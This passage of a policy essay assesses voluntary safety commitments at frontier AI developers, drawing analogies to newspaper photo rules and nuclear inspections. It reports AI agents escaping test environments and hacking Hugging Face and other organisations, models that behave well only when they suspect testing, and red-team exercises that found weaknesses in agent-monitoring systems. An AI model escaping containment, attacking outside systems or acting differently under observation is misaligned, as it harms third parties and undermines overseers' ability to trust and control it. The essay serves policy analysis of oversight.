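Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most careful check of the White House promises. They broke the eight promises into a detailed list of points and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54 per cent in the published version and 52 per cent in the preprint. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

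A zero means that the company published nothing that earned a point. Its weights may still be well guarded, and it has some reason not to reveal its security measures to potential thieves. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company is secretive or careless, so Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how they keep their promises in a form that others can verify. World Press Photo avoided this problem by demanding the original file. An earlier article, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also found shortcomings, although several people interviewed for it thought the promises were a good first step because companies could make them much faster than Congress could pass a law.

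The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader. A panel of experts grades nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) introduced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. The table compares overall grades and gives the July grades in two areas. "Existential safety" concerns how well companies have prepared to control AI far more capable than today's.

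| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
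| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some changes. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its old grade by 0.02 points and may have barely declined. xAI's decline is real, because it scored 0.65 and a D begins at 1.0. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI. Its panel grades companies on how adequate their practices are, so a company could keep every promise it made and still get a D. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, although all nine are trying to build more capable systems.

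According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These were the four highest-ranked companies, and most of the lowest-ranked ones had promised less to begin with.

### Two cases of restraint

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

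A company can also use a restriction like this to advertise how powerful its product is, so the reasons for it need checking. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. That is enough to justify a delay, but how much the delay achieved is less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 listed as reported to the software's maintainers.

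None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers hacking, so they had little to do with the company's best-known act of restraint and would not require it to do the same again.

The other case is the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026. The two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and both brought their own move to newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* also forbids customers from using its models to find new or better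 ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

The two competitors agreed on this quickly, for much the same reasons that news photographers agreed not to clone parts of their images. Computer security researchers have long held back the details of a flaw until others can repair it, so the companies were applying an established norm to a new tool. They also gave up little, since they can keep selling their models while keeping the methods secret. The Mythos Preview delay was a harder test because it held back a product.

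### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

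Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a legitimate confidentiality rule, and its staff may have broken it while doing what they believed their safety work required. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. When the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed Brian Walski, it printed the composite beside the two originals so readers could judge the decision. The *Times*'s rule also protected its readers, whereas confidentiality rules mainly protect the company, though they may also protect the public if the secret is dangerous.

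Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell outside evaluators. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report breaches of it and not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't yet tell how well such promises would work in a dispute like OpenAI's.

### What the law now adds

The Constitution kept the government out of editors' decisions when American newspapers wrote their photo rules. AI developers have had less protection from regulation, and several laws now apply to them.

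California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic says it deals with requirements like California's in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

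The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests.

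US federal policy has been voluntary on paper. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A draft had proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Fortune reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, wrote that officials went through the finished scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, and that how capable a model must be for the scheme to apply is classified.

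The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) therefore treats the arrangement as licensing in practice. That seems a fair description of the government's power, but licensing systems normally have published criteria, and companies here cannot look up what would get a model blocked.

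Congress has not passed any of the three major proposals its members have put forward to regulate frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block models but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, and allow limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

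Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He lists steps Anthropic has already taken voluntarily, starting with the evaluators. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, which would require a law or a binding agreement among its competitors.

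## Reputation, detection and gatekeepers at frontier AI developers

Most of what frontier developers do about safety is still voluntary. As with the photographers' rules, whether these measures work depends on what a company loses by not following them, who can find out, and who can refuse its product.

### Two breaches in one summer

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported a break-in. The following week OpenAI said that its own models had done it while the company was testing their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026). By the end of the month OpenAI had disclosed that the agent had also got into four other public services (Abdullahi, *Rogue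 OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

Neither company seems to have lost much business over this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Chris Cagnazzi of Presidio, a New York firm that sells computer systems to businesses, called the incident "extremely scary". But neither developer has announced a loss of customers or revenue, and a modest loss would be hard to see in companies growing this fast. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale that autumn. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models had hacked, about evaluating Anthropic's models.

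Governments reacted more strongly. The EU's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that the European Commission wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations in the EU. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. That is a serious sum, but it would be a legal penalty rather than a market one.

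### Selling credibility and selling capability

The *Los Angeles Times* dismissed Brian Walski because its business depended on readers believing its pictures. AI developers sell capable models, so a model that breaks out of a test environment and into another company's systems embarrasses its developer but also shows customers what the product can do.

Investors have punished developers for looking uncompetitive. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Many investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. It is hard to find a comparable fall after a safety failure.

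The contrast with newspapers is only partial, because businesses will not pay for an agent that leaks their files or deletes their records. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to prevent failures that hurt customers, but a much weaker one to prevent harm to strangers. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar split. It seems to have reduced accidents at members' plants but not routine emissions. The catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would mostly harm strangers.

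A developer can also present its failure as everyone's problem. In August OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster 2026, *OpenAI*). The phrase was fair, since other developers' agents could do the same and Anthropic's already had. But the *Toledo Blade* could not have responded to Allan Detrich's 79 altered pictures only by calling them a warning to journalism.

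Staff may be a better source of pressure than customers. Few people can train a frontier model, and those who can will find work at a rival within weeks. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned, complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic. Newspaper photographers had far less bargaining power. But resignations remove careful people from the company that worried them. OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute.

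### Looking for an original file

Photo editors could settle most disputes about alteration because the camera made a record before anyone had a reason to change it. AI developers keep many more records than a camera does, including logs of what their models did, test scores, staff surveys and model weights. An outsider with access to these records can compare them with a company's public account, much as an analyst compares a contest entry with its raw file.

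METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best examples. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on AI that automates research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too crude to show much, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

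The August report offers a subtler example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Nothing in the public version was false, and Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but most readers would have imagined a number well short of two. This was closer to heavily toning a photograph than to cloning parts of it, and only someone with both versions could have noticed.

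Such checks work on claims about what a company did or found, but they are much less useful for judging whether a model is safe, because that is a prediction. A raw file shows what was in front of the lens, but evaluators have to infer from tests what a model will do next year for millions of users. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and Apollo Research (2026) argued that this weakens the evidence because a model may behave well only during the test.

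### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, unusually deep access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

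This was still a small effort by the nuclear industry's standards. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 28 person-weeks. INPO's teams of about 20 spent some 40 person-weeks on site at each plant, not counting preparation and review, and returned every two years.

Anthropic then decided what METR could publish. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said that readers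 had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the missing details would help rivals go faster, publishing them could worsen the race that safety policies are supposed to restrain. But a company would also want to hide the same details to protect its lead, and readers can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. The subject of the assessment probably affected what was redacted. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The November assessment covered how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which is what it competes on.

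World Press Photo also keeps its evidence confidential and publishes only totals. But the contest, not the photographer, controls the check and decides what to publish, and a photographer who withholds a file cannot win a prize. Anthropic decided what to publish about itself and lost nothing by withholding the evidence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, but backs journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. INPO likewise withheld plants' grades from the public but shared them with the insurer.

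### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic widened METR's access while that assessment was still under way. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require redactions.

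Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

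The complaint about social ties is the least convincing. About a third of each INPO team worked for other nuclear companies, and the inspections were still tough. METR also does not depend on Anthropic's money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, and it has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Its reliance on the companies for access is a more serious problem. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and any of them could decline the next one, whereas a bank cannot refuse further supervision after an unfavourable report.

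Access also creates a security risk, because each evaluator that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believed that neither group had obtained anything sensitive, but called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

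### Models that stay inside the company

Newspaper readers could catch altered pictures because newspapers published them. A developer may use its best model internally for months before the public hears of it, or may never release it. Brinsa points out that such a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that the acceleration at Anthropic shows up only when the data include unreleased models.

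Unlike an unpublished photograph, an AI model can do harm before it is released, as Hugging Face found. OpenAI's admission came less than four weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR had tested the model for release, but the failure occurred during OpenAI's own testing, so a gatekeeper who decided only whether to release the model could not have stopped it.

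A company's own monitoring has the best chance of catching an internal model misbehaving, but outsiders have found weaknesses in it. According to METR's list of its work, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. These tests are a useful counterpart to a photo desk's spot checks, and the companies deserve credit for inviting them. They also show that an absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that there were none. After the summer's breaches, METR did a first scan of its own evaluations for agents that had hacked outsiders and found no evidence of any.

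### Who could refuse a model

Few companies can build frontier models, which resembles the concentration that allowed three wire agencies to impose much the same ban on photo manipulation. But the agencies judged pictures taken by other people and lost almost nothing by rejecting one out of thousands, whereas a developer judges its own model after spending heavily on it. At Anthropic, the two people who decide whether to go ahead are both co-founders. Publications were lenient about alterations made in their own offices, and developers have a much larger financial reason to be lenient.

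Cloud companies could screen AI models as a photo desk screens pictures. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the computing power on which developers train and sell their models, and could demand an outside review before hosting one. However, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. All three earn money from the models they host, and Google builds its own. A host that refused a popular model would lose income and probably send that model's customers to a competitor.

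Large customers are more like the newspapers that subscribed to a wire service. A bank could insist on seeing an evaluator's findings before signing a contract, and if enough customers did this, outside testing would become routine. But a bank would ask mainly about its own risks, such as leaks and errors. It has little reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, or what the developer's unreleased models are doing. The newspapers Campbell describes similarly left ethical questions to the agencies.

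Insurers helped to discipline nuclear operators. The nuclear insurer had few accidents from which to calculate premiums, so it used INPO's grades. An AI insurer would also have little history of losses, so it would first need inspectors whose grades it trusted. Even then, no insurer could pay for the worst cases.

Governments are the only outsiders known to have stopped a frontier model on safety or security grounds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, much as a photo desk can refuse a picture. But photographers could read Reuters's rules for rejecting pictures, while AI developers have no published test to meet. That makes it harder for developers to comply in advance and for anyone else to judge whether the government was right.

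### Models with published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse anyone access to the model. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on rented machines and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. Hugging Face could delete a dangerous model from its site, but copies would survive on other people's computers. Kill notices similarly could not remove copies of a picture already on social media.

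Open weights make detection easier because researchers can examine the model without asking permission, repeat one another's tests and publish everything without a company redacting the results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, and open models make tests easy to repeat. For detection, published weights are the closest AI equivalent of a photographer's original file. They show what the model is, but not what the developer knew about its dangers or how people are using it.

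The same was true of the White House's altered arrest picture, which outsiders could easily examine but could not keep from the public. Published weights also undermine other companies' restraint. If Anthropic withholds a dangerous ability and another company publishes a model with it some months later, Anthropic has only delayed its release by those months. The delay can still be valuable if people use it to repair software or prepare defences, as Project Glasswing was meant to allow.

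Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral publish weights, and they had three of the four lowest scores in the Future of Life Institute's July index. Those scores give little reason to rely on voluntary restraint across the industry. AP photographers could follow the agency's ban without worrying that a tabloid would ignore it, because the tabloid's fakes did not make AP's pictures less true. A careful AI developer's good conduct does not protect it from careless competitors in the same way.

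### Harm that cannot be withdrawn

Reuters could send out a kill notice and a corrected version of Adnan Hajj's picture. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers almost as quickly, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it, such as stealing medical records. No one can recall a published method for breaking a code either, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their own methods in December.

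This affects the test of whether a breach is profitable, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, and a $5 billion safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to the world but at most $1 billion to the company's shareholders, even if everyone would know at once who was to blame, so the shareholders would do better to skip it. Some leaders plainly care about the other $9 billion, but then the safeguard depends on their conscience rather than their reputational stakes.

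The photographers' penalties were adequate partly because most of the alterations that ended careers did little harm, and the photographers lost far more than anyone else did.

Newsrooms and photo contests could also learn from public mistakes they could recover from, writing a rule after one case and testing it in the next. The *Charlotte Observer* set a clear limit on darkening after Patrick Schneider's first case, Reuters tightened its rules after Hajj's, and World Press Photo began checking every finalist after the dispute over Paul Hansen's funeral picture.

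AI developers have had some failures of this useful kind. The Hugging Face breach was real, public and limited, and METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved in it. The industry could learn a good deal by studying every such incident openly, but it would mostly learn about small incidents. Developers may get no harmless warning before a model helps somebody make a biological weapon.

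### The argument for leaving safety to the developers

Developers know their models better than any regulator does, and their rules can change as fast as the technology. In 2026, Anthropic revised its policy several times, while Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. METR received detailed access because a company chose to give it, not because an American statute required it. Anthropic and OpenAI also coordinated quickly on cryptography when they had a shared reason to. On this view, a heavy law would lock in today's poor tests and make companies treat outside evaluators as adversaries and show them as little as possible.

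Photography offers some support for the idea that voluntary rules can change faster than regulation. The *Observer* could rewrite its rules within weeks of Schneider's suspension, when a regulator might still have been holding hearings. Voluntary rules can also give legislators a model for compulsory ones. Developers had been publishing safety frameworks for more than two years when California began requiring the largest of them to do so, so legislators could see what such a document looked like.

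Developers can abandon voluntary commitments as quickly as they adopt them. Anthropic could drop its promise not to train potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards as easily as it had made it. A company can invite evaluators in during a good year and limit their access in a bad one. The argument that developers have the expertise is stronger, but it supports letting them write the technical details more than letting them decide whether anybody checks.

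### The argument against

Critics of self-regulation can point out that frontier AI lacks most of what made the photographers' rules effective. Customers do not reliably punish harm to strangers, outsiders see only what a company shows them, and the companies do for themselves the checking that photo desks did for photographers. A developer that complies may also lose its lead. King and Lenox found that an industry programme without penalties attracted more polluting firms and did not measurably make them cleaner. AI companies have joined several such programmes since 2023.

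Defenders of the companies can fairly reply that a regulator would have the same difficulty measuring danger and would probably have to hire from the same small group of people. They can also fairly say that government power can be arbitrary, as the unpublished criteria behind the June withdrawal suggest. These are reasons to give a regulator competent staff and published criteria, but they don't show that voluntary rules are enough. The nuclear industry's experience also suggests that voluntary rules and regulation can be combined, since INPO's private inspections worked with the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

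### Measures that would supply a missing condition

Several current proposals would supply one of the missing conditions. The insurance proposal in the table is an adaptation of the nuclear industry's practice.

| Measure | Source | Condition it would supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies, with access the company cannot revoke | Amodei's call for a law; SAFE AI Act draft | Detection | Few people are qualified |
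| Unredacted evidence for Congress or a regulator | Piper's subpoena proposal | Detection | Secrets may leak |
| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | California and New York laws | Detection | The company must notice the incident first |
| Liability for harm to third parties | SAFE AI Act draft | Stakes | A company cannot pay more than it has |
| Compulsory insurance priced on inspectors' grades | Nuclear industry | Stakes and a gatekeeper | Nobody yet issues such grades |
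| Government approval before release | MONITOR Act | A gatekeeper | Misses internal models and foreign open weights |

Access should come first, because the other measures depend on it. Courts cannot assign blame for a disaster, insurers cannot set premiums and officials cannot approve models without evidence chosen by someone other than the developer. Having an evaluator the company could not dismiss would also answer Gyges's most serious objection. More promises like those in the September accord would add little, because companies could still choose their outside evaluator and decide what that person may publish.

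Approval before release would provide a check like the one photo desks once did, but it would come too late to prevent the failure that developers have actually had. OpenAI's more capable model broke into Hugging Face without ever being released to the public. A rule to prevent a repeat would have to apply when a company first gives a new model tools and a connection that might lead to the internet.
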